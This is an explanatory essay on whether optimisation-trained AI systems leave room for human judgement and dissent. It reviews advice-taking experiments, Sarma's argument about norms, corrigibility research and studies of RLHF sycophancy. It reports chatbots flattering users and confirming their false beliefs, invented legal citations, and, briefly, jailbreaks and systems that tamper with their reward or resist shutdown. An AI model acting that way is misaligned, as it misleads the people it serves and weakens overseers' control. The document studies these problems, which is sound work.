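# Can Optimisation-Based AI Systems Preserve Human Reasoning and Dissent?

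## What happens to a person's judgement when a machine gives advice

An optimisation-based system is a computer program that has been adjusted to score as high as possible on some numerical measure. Engineers choose the measure and supply examples rather than writing a rule for each case, and an automatic procedure then changes the program's internal numbers in small steps that raise the score. For a program that flags suspicious benefit claims, the measure may be the share of past claims it sorts correctly. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first learn to predict text. Developers then usually train them further on human ratings, in which people pick the better of two answers. A second program, the reward model, learns from these choices to give any answer a single score, and developers train the language model to produce answers that score higher.

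Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond AI advice* that many of these systems now match human performance, and sometimes exceed it, in medical diagnosis, geopolitical forecasting and the detection of misinformation. Usually the machine recommends and a person accepts or rejects, partly because law and public opinion call for a human who is accountable for the result. This assumes that the person still exercises judgement, which the systems' scores don't measure. A claims program is scored on whether it sorts claims correctly, and a chatbot on whether raters prefer its answers. Whether people who use such systems can still reason for themselves and disagree depends first on how advice affects their judgement.

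### Terms

Suppose a council office has to decide which housing benefit claims are fraudulent, and a program marks each file "suspicious" or "clear" before a caseworker opens it.

The caseworker exercises independent judgement when she reaches a conclusion from the evidence by her own standard. She may read the bank statements and decide that the claim is honest, or she may decide that the statements don't settle the matter, which also counts as a conclusion here. She can still use the program's mark as one piece of evidence among several.

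Reliance is following a machine's advice. Overreliance is following advice that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting advice that is right. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) separates these terms from trust because they describe behaviour. It gives the example of a programmer who accepts machine-written code with a security hole despite having the expertise to do otherwise. Trust can lead people to overrely, but so can a deadline. A caseworker who thinks poorly of a program may still follow its advice when she has forty files left on a Friday afternoon.

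An override is a decision that departs from the machine's recommendation, as when a claims officer clears a claim marked suspicious. The decision may be good or bad. Dissent goes further because it is an open objection that the office has to record and answer, as when she tells her manager that the program keeps flagging people with irregular working hours. Repeated overrides made in silence would change neither the program nor the office's trust in it.

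A decision is contestable if the person it affects can challenge it, have it reconsidered and, if it is wrong, have it reversed. A complaints form doesn't meet that test if it reaches nobody with the power to restore the payment. In practice, a review doesn't meet it either if the official looks at the same mark and follows it again. The claimant's protection therefore depends partly on the reviewing official's independent judgement.

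### The advice experiment

Most laboratory work on the subject follows one procedure. A participant looks at a case and gives a first answer, sees the machine's answer, and then keeps or changes their own. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people follow AI advice when they should, and 20 of them used this sequence. Four showed the advice together with the case, often as one part of a larger set of experiments. That design leaves no record of what the person would have answered alone.

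That record makes the procedure informative. In a case with one right and one wrong answer, the final answer reveals little about the effect of the advice if the first answer agreed with it. If the first answer conflicted with the advice, there are four possible outcomes.

| First answer | Machine's advice | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | The person rightly keeps their own answer |
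| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | The person rightly takes the advice |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance |

Researchers disagree about how to score some of the cases the table leaves out, such as when the participant's first answer and the machine's advice are both wrong and the participant stays wrong. An older method counts this as overreliance because the final answer matches bad advice. A newer one, which Raees and Papangelis trace to Schemmer and colleagues, excludes the case because the participant may have made the same error without following the advice. It uses two measures instead. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch when they began wrong and the advice was right, and relative self-reliance is how often they keep their answer when they began right and the advice was wrong. Ten of the 22 experiments used the newer method.

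The most common measure was still the accuracy of the final answer, which 16 of the experiments reported. Eight reported how often people agreed with the machine, and eight how often they switched after seeing its answer. Agreement is an especially weak measure of a person's judgement, because someone who agrees with the machine on 95 files out of 100 may have checked every file or none.

Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on subjects from skin lesions to deepfake videos. The AI was right in 77% of cases. When it correctly contradicted a person's first answer, people switched to its answer only 34% of the time. When it contradicted a correct first answer, they kept their own 80% of the time. People who had already chosen an answer mostly stuck to it, which protected them from bad advice but also meant they missed much of the benefit of good advice.

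### Sensitivity and evidence threshold

Advice can also change how much evidence a person wants before saying yes, and accuracy is a poor measure of that change. Signal detection theory separates this threshold from the person's ability to tell signal from noise. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a paper on when language models should act, describes the theory as a model of an observer who reports a signal whenever the evidence passes a threshold.

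Signal detection theory starts from two rates. The hit rate, H, is the share of fraudulent claims that the caseworker calls fraudulent. The false alarm rate, F, is the share of honest claims that she calls fraudulent. The theory assumes that each file contains some amount of evidence of fraud. The amounts for honest files follow a bell curve around a low value, and the amounts for fraudulent files follow a bell curve of the same width around a higher value. She says "fraud" whenever the evidence exceeds a certain level. Her sensitivity, d', is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations, and it measures how well she tells the two kinds of claim apart. Her evidence threshold, c, is the position of that level relative to the midpoint between the centres.

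Neither the curves nor the line is visible, but the two rates are enough to recover them. The function Z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve: Z(0.50) is 0, Z(0.80) is about 0.84 and Z(0.20) is about −0.84. Put the centre of the honest curve at 0, the centre of the fraudulent curve at d' and the line at k. F is the part of the honest curve that lies beyond k, so Z(F) = −k. H is the part of the fraudulent curve beyond k, so Z(H) = d' − k. Subtracting gives

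d' = Z(H) − Z(F)

The midpoint between the centres is at d'/2, so the line lies k − d'/2 away from it, and the same substitutions give

c = −0.5[Z(H) + Z(F)]

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, apply both formulas to people working with AI advice. A person with a positive c is conservative, needing a lot of evidence before saying yes, and a person with a negative c is liberal.

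Suppose the caseworker reviews 200 files, 100 of them fraudulent. Working alone, she catches 80 of the frauds and wrongly accuses 20 honest claimants, so H is 0.80 and F is 0.20. Her sensitivity is 0.84 + 0.84, or 1.68, and her threshold is 0. With the program's advice, she catches 90 frauds and wrongly accuses 34 honest claimants, so H is 0.90 and F is 0.34. Her sensitivity is now 1.28 + 0.41, or 1.69, which is practically the same, but her threshold has dropped to about −0.43.

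Her accuracy has fallen from 160 files out of 200 to 156, or from 80% to 78%, and a manager who watched only that figure would see little change. She can tell fraud from honesty as well as she could before, but she now needs less evidence to call somebody a fraud, and as a result she has wrongly accused 14 more honest people.

How much the shift in threshold changes accuracy depends on the mix of cases. If only 20 of the 200 files were fraudulent, the same changes in H and F would reduce accuracy from 80% to about 68%, because the lower threshold would mostly affect honest claimants. Accuracy changes far less when the cases are evenly balanced, which makes the shift harder to detect.

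An office that loses more from a missed fraud than from a false accusation should have a low threshold. The problem is a threshold that shifts without anyone deciding to change it. Benk and Miller found that a recommendation on the screen was enough to lower the threshold, while accuracy stayed the same.

Berger and colleagues apply the same method to the advice itself. Here a hit means taking contradictory advice that is right, and a false alarm means taking contradictory advice that is wrong. Their pooled rates of 34% for hits and 20% for false alarms give a sensitivity of about 0.43 and a threshold of about 0.63. The exact values don't mean much because they are averages over very different tasks, but they agree with the conclusion Berger and colleagues draw from their own model, that people are poor at telling good advice from bad and also take too little advice.

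### When people can ask before they answer

Chatbots often reach people before they have a first answer to defend. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School studied this situation in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), which reports three experiments with 1,372 participants in all. Each participant was given seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

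In the first study, 121 people solved puzzles alone and 238 could consult ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, in a window beside the puzzles. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer on some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer on the others, always with a short, confident rationale. People who worked alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. People with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was set to give the correct answer and 31.5% when it was set to give the wrong one. Both averages include many puzzles on which they didn't consult the chatbot, since they used it on only a little over half. When they did consult it, they adopted 79.8% of its wrong answers and 92.7% of its right ones.

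Putting those two adoption rates into the formulas gives a sensitivity to the quality of the advice of about 0.62, not far from the figure for the pooled datasets, and a threshold of about −1.14, on the opposite side of zero from the pooled threshold. In both settings people were bad at telling good advice from bad, but those who had already answered leaned towards refusing it, while those who could ask first leaned heavily towards accepting it. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ and some of the people who "followed" a right answer had probably worked it out for themselves. Still, this contrast is why some designers favour forcing steps, which make people think before they can accept advice.

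The chatbot also made people more confident. On a scale of 0 to 100, average confidence was 77.0 with the chatbot and 65.3 without it, although about half of its answers were wrong. People who happened to receive more wrong answers were not measurably less confident than people who received fewer.

Shaw and Nave call the pattern cognitive surrender, meaning the adoption of an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. The adoption rate alone doesn't quite establish that scrutiny was minimal, because a person who reads the chatbot's rationale, half follows it and is misled will also give the wrong answer. The figures do show that any checking people did caught only one wrong answer in five.

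A second study, with 485 people, set a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle for about half of them. Unaided accuracy was 46.9% without the limit and 32.6% with it. People followed wrong advice about as often in both groups, 74.6% of the time without the limit and 72.3% with it. Among people who opened the chat at least twice, those under the limit got 71.3% of puzzles right when the chatbot was right, which is more than people managed unaided with no limit. When the chatbot was wrong, they got 12.1% right, little more than a third of the unaided score under the same limit.

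The third study tested whether pay and feedback would make people scrutinise the chatbot's advice more. Half of its 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned at once whether each answer was right. They rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, against 20.0% in the group without pay or feedback, and followed right advice slightly more often, 92.2% against 87.6%. In signal detection terms, sensitivity to the quality of the advice rose from about 0.31 to about 1.22, while the threshold for accepting it moved only from −1.00 to −0.81. People became better at picking out the machine's errors, which is more useful than becoming suspicious of it in general. Shaw and Nave tested pay and feedback together, so it isn't clear which caused the improvement. Even in this group, people got 45.5% right where the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64.2% on a puzzle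 without it.

### Losing "I don't know"

Unlike those experiments, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) counted refusals to answer, and made them its main measure. Across five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose details that rarely appear in text online so that their language model, StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash, would almost always invent an answer.

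In the first experiment, with 314 people, those without the AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for those who could consult it. The live model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment on 310 new people, using stored wrong answers instead. The drop was larger, from 44% to 3%. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically, as an AI summary does at the top of a search page, and the result was much the same.

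People with the AI answered more questions, but without money at stake they got only 9.2% right, compared with 27.5% for people without it. Some of them must have given up answers that they would otherwise have got right. In the one experiment that asked about confidence, the average was 29.6 out of 100 without the AI and 75.9 with it. When correct answers earned money and wrong ones cost it, the averages were 37.7 and 73.5.

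Marcoccia and colleagues expected money to restore some caution, but less when people had the AI. They paid ten cents for a right answer, took ten cents for a wrong one and gave nothing for declining, so answering made sense only for someone who thought they had a better than even chance of being right. In the fourth experiment, where participants saw a reminder of these terms with every question, the proportion of refusals rose from 0.32 to 0.41 without the AI and from 0.02 to 0.08 with it. The increase was similarly small in both groups, contrary to the prediction. Participants also consulted the AI less, on an average of 4.53 questions out of six instead of 5.27. Even so, the published rates imply that people with the AI lost about six cents per question, while those without it lost about half a cent.

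Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough to respond. A more charitable reading is that the participants' standard stayed the same and they thought they had more evidence, since they had just read a confident answer and nobody had warned them that the tool was very unreliable on film details. The data are consistent with both readings. The researchers also leave open whether the effect comes from trust, a sense that committing to an answer had fewer downsides, or fluency alone.

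### When following the machine is reasonable

Both teams made the machine wrong on purpose, because only bad advice separates people who weigh it from people who copy it. When advice is right, both groups give the same answer, and following it is usually sensible anyway. But this made the machines far less reliable than the ones people now use. Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong on about half of the puzzles, and Step 3.5 Flash got the film questions wrong almost every time. When Marcoccia and colleagues put the same questions to newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all of them failed on the hardest one but were frequently right on the rest. Marcoccia and colleagues write that it is untested whether refusals collapse in the same way when the advice is usually correct.

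In Shaw and Nave's first study, people working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. If people behaved the same way however reliable the chatbot was, then based on the study's accuracy figures, they would do better with it than alone once it was right on more than about 36% of the puzzles. With a chatbot that was right 90% of the time, they would score about 67%. Somebody who copied every answer without reading the puzzle would score 90%, so on accuracy alone, the participants would be deferring too little.

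Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to AI may be entirely rational in structured tasks where it is more accurate than people, according to *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Wharton Executive Education's account for managers of their work. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Shaw said the next question to study is when it is good to hand over one's thinking, and named education and health care among the places where he would not want that to happen.

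The assumption behind that arithmetic is doubtful, though. People who have often seen a machine be right tend to check it less, so the share of errors they catch may shrink as errors become rarer. But an occasional glaring mistake may stand out more against a good record. A benefit office with a good program needs to know how often its caseworkers would catch an error that turns up once in fifty files, and experiments in which the machine is wrong half the time or more can't measure that.

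## The argument that optimisation cannot respect norms

Since people often miss a machine's errors, an office might look for a machine that follows the rules by itself, such as a claims program that never accuses anyone without evidence and stops when the evidence runs out. Radha Sarma argued in February 2026 that optimisation can't produce such a machine. She presents this as a proof about optimisation itself, so larger models and better data would make no difference. If she is right, norms can govern only the people around an optimisation-based system, and the arrangement depends on their judgement.

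### The argument

A norm is a standard for what one ought to do or believe. For example, a lawyer shouldn't cite a case without checking that it exists. Lawyers in the American case Mata v. Avianca broke this norm when they filed citations a chatbot had invented.

Sarma begins by distinguishing following a norm from merely matching it. A recording and a witness can produce the same words in court, but only the witness answers for their truth. She argues that a norm governs a system if and only if the system meets two conditions. It must have some boundaries that it won't trade away for any amount of anything else, which she calls incommensurability. It must also have a mechanism that suspends its work when something threatens one of those boundaries, which she calls apophatic responsiveness. A lawyer who stops writing because they can't confirm that a case exists has such a mechanism.

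She adds that a system can't reason its way to the halt. A monitor that works by calculation uses the same capacities it is supposed to check, and an overloaded system can't reliably calculate that it is overloaded. A second monitor to check the first would have the same weakness, as would any further monitor. So the trigger has to work more like pain, which makes us pull a hand off a hot stove before we deliberate.

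Sarma argues that systems trained on human ratings fail both conditions. The reward model combines accuracy, politeness and caution into one number, so a gain in one can make up for a loss in another. If accuracy adds 100 points to the score, the system will give it up for 101 points of user satisfaction. The system also never stops, because it treats a forbidden answer as one with a very low score and moves on to the best remaining answer.

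Sarma concludes that optimisation-based systems are instruments, however closely their output resembles professional judgement. She attributes their flattery, invented facts and unfaithful reasoning to their reliance on optimisation, and thinks training can only patch individual cases. She therefore argues that people must uphold the norms, but warns that reviewers working to quotas become box-checkers.

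### What the training score does to the finished model

A deployed language model doesn't normally compute a reward. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, describes how it calculates a probability for each possible next word or word fragment and draws one. Developers can make it always take the most likely one, but then it is still maximising a probability. The reward was used earlier, during training, to adjust the model's internal numbers.

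Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) makes this distinction for methods that adjust behaviour directly towards whatever scored well. Turner argues that a system trained this way will not, in general, pursue reward.

The training objective is often not pure maximisation either. *PoEM* (2026), a paper on predicting the results of such training, uses a common form:

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

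Here r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x, π is the model's distribution over answers, and π_ref is the same distribution before this stage of training. KL measures how far the two have moved apart, and β sets the price of moving. To find the best π for a given prompt, set the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero, with a constant to keep the probabilities summing to one. This gives r(y) − β ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)] = constant, and therefore

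π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Under this formula, a trained model does not always produce the top-scoring answer. In Sarma's example, suppose there are only two possible answers, an accurate one that scores 100 and a pleasing but false one that scores 101, and that the model originally gave the accurate answer 90% of the time. A pure maximiser would always give the false answer, but the trained model gives it about 23% of the time with β at 1, and about 11% with β at 10.

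But her point about exchange still holds, because a large enough reward for a false answer can outweigh any score given to accuracy. If the false answer's score rises to 110, then with β at 1 the model gives it more than 99.9% of the time.

This describes an ideal solution on the cases used in training. On a new case, the model's behaviour depends on what it has learned. If the reward nearly always favoured accuracy in training, the model may have acquired a habit of accuracy that persists where the reward would have favoured flattery. It may equally have learned to flatter. Sarma replies that any trained habit is by definition a weighted component of the reward, and she points to jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to do what it normally refuses. Jailbreaks are good evidence that those models' refusals fail under pressure, but they don't show that training could never produce refusals that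 withstand it.

Some designs do fit her description. In certain reasoning systems, a scoring procedure picks among several candidate answers at run time. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026) covers agents whose choices depend on how much reward they have already collected for each goal, so they must keep track of it after deployment. In an online discussion, *When is reward ever the optimization target*, Seth Herd argues that the advanced agents most worth worrying about will maximise reward unless their builders take great care to prevent it.

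### Optimising without an exchange rate

Sarma also assumes that an optimiser must put all its values on one scale. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) compare three ways of combining safety with another goal, using a path-planning problem in which the shorter route crosses an unsafe area. Suppose that route takes 10 minutes with a 1% risk of an accident, and a detour takes 14 minutes with no risk.

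| Method | Rule | When it takes the direct route |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | Minimise time + λ × risk | When λ is below 400 minutes |
| Constraint | Minimise time, with risk no higher than δ | When δ is 1% or more |
| Strict order | Minimise risk, and use time only to choose between equally safe routes | Never |

Sarma describes the penalty method, in which λ sets how heavily an accident counts against a plan. Under a constraint with δ set to zero, or under a strict order, the system would choose the detour even if it took a week.

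The strict order can't be rewritten as a penalty with a very large λ. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences obey four axioms behaves as if maximising the expected value of a single number. One of the axioms, continuity, requires that for any three outcomes ranked best, middle and worst, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as getting the middle one for certain. Where an unsafe outcome is involved, Shakerinava and colleagues replace continuity with an axiom called "Safety First", under which any chance of that outcome, however small, makes a gamble worse than every safe alternative. The gamble that continuity requires then doesn't exist, so no single number can represent the preferences. They can be represented by two numbers compared in order, first the probability of staying safe and then the expected value if safe. Choosing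 the best option by this pair is still optimisation, so optimisation doesn't by itself make every value tradeable.

Sarma replies that under a strict order the system must at some point stop working on the first goal and turn to the second, and that this point shows how much the first goal is worth relative to the second. She is right about versions with some tolerance, in which a route within, say, half a percentage point of the lowest risk counts as equally safe. A truly strict order has no such point, because the second goal only breaks exact ties.

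Strict norms are impractical, though. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that driving always carries some chance of killing somebody, so a robot that gave "do not kill" absolute priority might refuse to fetch a coffee by car. A usable robot must tolerate some risk of killing, and then Sarma's answer applies to it. But that answer also applies to a woman who drives to the café. She accepts a small risk of killing someone, and nobody concludes that the norm against killing doesn't constrain her.

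Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, agrees with Sarma about single rewards but reaches a different conclusion. Nayebi proves that no single reward can meet all five standard criteria for corrigibility (staying open to correction and shutdown) across a class of situations in which a system can be switched off or can tamper with its own reward. Nayebi instead proposes five separate values, in this order: deferring to the human, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. The task reward is capped, and the gaps between the values' weights are large enough that doing the task better can never make up for lying or acting without approval.

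In Sarma's example, capping user satisfaction at 50 would stop it from ever outweighing an accuracy bonus of 100. However, the weighted values still add up to one number, so the system can accept some risk of inaccuracy in return for more satisfaction. An answer that is certainly accurate but pleases nobody scores 100, while an answer with a 90% chance of being accurate and full satisfaction has an expected score of 90 + 50, or 140. This problem doesn't arise for deference in Nayebi's model, because waiting for the human's approval is an action the system can choose directly. When a system has to learn the values from data, Nayebi's guarantee becomes an upper limit on the probability of a violation, and that limit grows with the learning error.

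### Where the system ends

Engineers can also put the boundary outside the optimiser, for example in a filter that blocks forbidden outputs. Sarma calls this external management and says the need for a filter confirms that the optimiser has no boundaries of its own. She says the same of GRACE, a design that separates moral reasoning from the pursuit of the task (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026, *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*). GRACE's moral component works with explicit reasons in a formal logic. A stronger reason can override a weaker one without deleting it, so the inference also serves as a justification for the result.

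Sarma's argument here shows something only about the optimising component, which she treats as the whole system by definition. She counts the prefrontal cortex, which can override reward signals from elsewhere in the brain, as part of the person. She also requires the halting mechanism to be outside the process it interrupts, and she describes it by what it does, without saying how to build it. It is hard to see why a component that fits this description should stop counting because an engineer added it. In an appendix, she allows that each mixed system must be examined empirically to determine whether its non-optimising component is a genuine halting mechanism. This is difficult to reconcile with her verdict on GRACE.

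Her better objection to filters is that they enforce a finite list, while norms apply to endlessly varied situations. A filter that blocks the word "fraud" in letters to claimants will let through a letter that insinuates fraud. An office can measure how much a given filter misses.

The same issue arises when a program halts, as when a claims program returns "insufficient evidence" and passes the file to a person. Sarma would say that an optimiser produces this output only because it scored well, so it isn't a real suspension. Her test therefore concerns why the program stops. For the claimant, the cause matters if it makes the stop less reliable, for instance if pressure to clear files could raise the score of a guess. Her argument about monitors gives a reason to build the check separately from the program it checks. An external filter can meet that requirement better than a trained tendency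 to stop.

### Brains as a counterexample

Humans are also products of optimisation. Evolution selected their ancestors for reproductive success, and according to an influential theory called predictive processing, the brain continuously works to reduce its prediction errors. If optimisation ruled out norms, humans would also seem to have none.

Sarma answers that neither process determines every state of a human brain. Evolution produced mechanisms that now operate on their own principles, including those that let a person stop and refuse. An executive pursuing higher earnings can still stop at a legal limit, even if she often fails to.

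However, this answer also applies to trained models. Once training ends, the finished model runs on whatever mechanisms training left in it. Sarma can say that these do not include a capacity to halt, but that is a claim about particular networks. Establishing it would require examining them, which her proof was supposed to make unnecessary.

Sarma holds that outsiders can never confirm that something has the capacity to stop, but can confirm from systematic failures that it lacks that capacity. But people also fail systematically. In the film-question experiments, those who could consult a chatbot almost stopped declining to answer. She could say that these people kept the capacity to stop and didn't use it, but a defender of a model that sometimes answers "I don't know" could say the same of the model.

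### Can a machine act on a reason?

The legal scholar Amin Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) reaches a similar conclusion without requiring a halt. *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* describes an imaginary creature that predicts a human judge's rulings word for word from statistical patterns in earlier texts. It rules that Tom must pay Chris ten shillings. If Tom asks why, the creature's true explanation is that certain arrangements of characters tend to follow others. That explains how the creature produced the ruling but doesn't justify the debt, so Tom could reasonably dismiss the ruling.

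An AI judge would be in the same position even if it never made a mistake. It could print a persuasive justification, but that text would be another prediction, not the basis of the decision. Ebrahimi Afrouzi's standard is low enough that a human judge who applied rules mechanically would meet it, because a rule is at least the kind of thing that can justify a ruling.

He replies that the comparison with brains confuses levels. Neurons correspond to a computer's circuits, and thought corresponds to its statistical processing. He says that conscious reasoning doesn't reduce to the activity of neurons, whereas an algorithm does reduce to the activity of circuits.

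Functionalists, who define mental states by their causal roles, would reject that asymmetry. Sekatskaya argues in *Against Coercion* (2026) that critics confuse the training objective, predicting the next word, with the mechanism a network develops to achieve it. If the best way to predict legal arguments is to represent the considerations behind them, training may produce a mechanism that uses those considerations. She regards current reasoning models as responsive to reasons in a weak sense.

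Keshet takes the opposite view. A thermometer showing 22°C is about the temperature only because people read it that way, and he thinks a language model's output gets its meaning the same way. He argues that drawing answers at random adds variety but doesn't make the model the author of any of them.

The behaviour of AI systems can't settle this dispute, but it is relevant to how far people should rely on them. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) found that even the best models it tested were often inconsistent in elementary inferences, such as inferring "you may do this" from "you must do this".

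In *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* (2026), Brendan Fleig-Goldstein, a philosopher at Brown University, proposes a test for commitment that doesn't depend on looking inside the machine. On this test, a system is committed to a goal if it changes its approach as its limitations change, to keep doing the best it can. Commitments come in degrees. One vegan eats meat when she is very hungry and nothing else is available, another only when starving on an island, and a third would rather die. One commitment is stronger than another if every condition that breaks it also breaks the other, but some conditions break only the other.

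For Sarma, a machine whose boundary gives way under enough pressure never had a boundary. Fleig-Goldstein would treat the hungry vegan as committed up to a point, and he allows that a machine could be too. The benefit office could use his approach to test its program by removing the bank statements from a set of files, cutting the processing time, or adding an instruction to find more fraud. A program that began returning "insufficient evidence" on the files without statements would show some commitment to accusing nobody without evidence. If it kept flagging people at the old rate, the office would know the conditions under which that commitment fails.

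### What follows for design

If Sarma is right, an office should treat every consequential output as a hypothesis and have someone check it against professional standards. Staff shouldn't defer to the program as they might to a colleague, and its screen should look like an instrument panel, without a first-person voice. The office would also need to keep its junior posts, because people learn to do the checking there. Responsibility would stay with the designers, the office and its staff. Keshet also leaves responsibility with people, though his reason is that the machine has no commitments to answer for.

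If she is wrong, designers have more options. They can set a few absolute limits, rank the most important values above the task, keep the checking component separate, and test how well each limit holds under pressure. A system that learns from data could still commit violations, so some human checking would remain. Staff would also have better reason to follow the program, and so less reason to work cases out for themselves.

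Either way, it is unclear whether the people around the system would keep their own judgement. Sarma's remedy depends on reviewers noticing errors, yet in the puzzle experiments even people who received pay and immediate feedback accepted wrong advice more often than they rejected it. A program with firm boundaries might make fewer false accusations, but if it marked each file before the caseworker opened it, she would still start from its answer.

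## Changing what the system is trained to maximise

Even if Sarma is right that no score can make a system respect a norm, the choice of score affects what the system tells its users. Chatbot developers usually base the score on human raters' approval of its answers. If raters prefer answers that agree with them, the model will tend to agree with its users. If raters disagree with one another, it will tend to give everybody the majority's answer. Researchers have proposed changes to training to address each problem. Some have also tried rewarding a system for its effect on the user, such as whether the user gets better at the task.

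### Why approval produces agreement

Researchers call an assistant sycophantic when it agrees with users or flatters them even though a correction would serve them better. For example, a sycophantic chatbot might confirm a claimant's belief that he has three months to appeal against a decision when he has only one.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, trace what happens next through two stages of training. Developers usually fit the reward model with the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the gap between two answers' scores is the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one to the other:

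r(1) − r(2) = ln[P / (1 − P)]

If 73% of raters prefer the answer that confirms the mistake, that answer scores about one point more than the correction.

Training on these scores with the penalty weight β reweights each answer's original probability by exp(r/β), as in Sarma's accuracy example. With β at 1, a chatbot that originally confirmed the mistake 20% of the time would do so about 40% of the time after training. One that started at 1% would reach less than 3%, so a model that is sure of its facts changes least. Training harder, by lowering β to 0.1, would remove that protection and raise the 1% to more than 99%.

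The reward model can score agreement lower on average even when raters prefer it in most comparisons, because the size of each majority matters too. Suppose the chatbot has one way of correcting the claimant and ten equally likely ways of confirming his mistake. Raters prefer nine of the ten to the correction by 60 to 40, but the tenth is so fawning that 99% of them prefer the correction. The log-odds in favour of agreement are 0.41 for each of the nine and −4.60 for the tenth. Their average is slightly below zero, so very gentle training would make the chatbot agree less. With β at 1, however, a chatbot that began by agreeing half the time would agree about 57% of the time, because training almost eliminates the fawning answer and makes the nine popular ones more frequent.

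Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models score agreement with the user above correction. They took factual questions, added a wrong suggestion or a challenge from the user, and scored 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. On those prompts, when a model wrote several answers and only the highest-scoring one was kept, sycophancy rose with the number of answers. On the remaining prompts, the same procedure made the model more truthful. Optimisation therefore amplified whichever tendency the reward already had, which was accuracy for most prompts.

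Raters may favour agreement because it feels kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this bias is worst when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers, as users do when they press a thumbs-up button.

Their proposed repair subtracts a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief. The penalty is just large enough to stop training from raising agreement above the starting model's level, and they prove that this changes the trained model as little as possible. They haven't tested it in training, although they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy. The method needs a program that reliably detects agreement, including agreement by selective framing, and training may favour answers that the program misclassifies. Developers also need to know which prompts contain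 false beliefs, which they can establish for appeal deadlines but not for whether the council should cap rents.

### What agreeable assistants do to people's judgement

The strongest evidence of harm comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The study used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged the poster to be wrong in every case, but eleven leading models endorsed the poster's conduct in 51% of cases on average.

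They then asked 800 people to recall a real conflict and discuss it with a chatbot for eight rounds. One version endorsed what the participant had done and the other disapproved. People who talked to the endorsing version felt 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted it more, and rated themselves 13% more likely to return to it. The effects on judgement were larger in two experiments where 1,605 people imagined themselves in somebody else's quarrel. In one of these, some participants believed a person had written the advice. Those who knew it came from an AI trusted it less, but it influenced them just as much.

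The study had no neutral version of the chatbot, because participants tended to read neutral answers as endorsement. Its figures therefore compare the effects of endorsement and disapproval, and don't show how far the agreeable chatbot moved people from the view they would have reached alone. Nobody could check who was right in the real conflicts, so the imagined ones, where outside readers had already found the person at fault, are better evidence of distorted judgement.

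*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) argues that agreement can mislead even someone who reasons perfectly. Suppose a computer draws numbers from 1 to 100, and a user wrongly suspects that it draws only even ones. A sycophantic assistant offers even numbers as examples. Each is twice as likely under the user's rule (1 in 50) as under the real one (1 in 100), so a user who mistakes the examples for actual draws should double the odds on the wrong rule each time, raising them 32-fold after five examples. Five actual draws would almost certainly have included an odd number, which would have refuted the user's rule. In the paper's experiment, people who used an ordinary GPT chatbot became 5.4 points more confident on average between the first and third rounds, a small change compared with the standard deviation of 22.7 points.

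An experiment with a proper control group points the other way. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) gave 1,500 people decisions drawn from 30 tasks, such as dividing money with a stranger or forecasting the stock market. Participants said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after talking to a chatbot. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the person's leaning. Even so, among people who had leaned in opposite directions, the choices of those who talked to the chatbot ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than the choices of those who decided alone. A chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic left choices about as far apart as they were without a chatbot.

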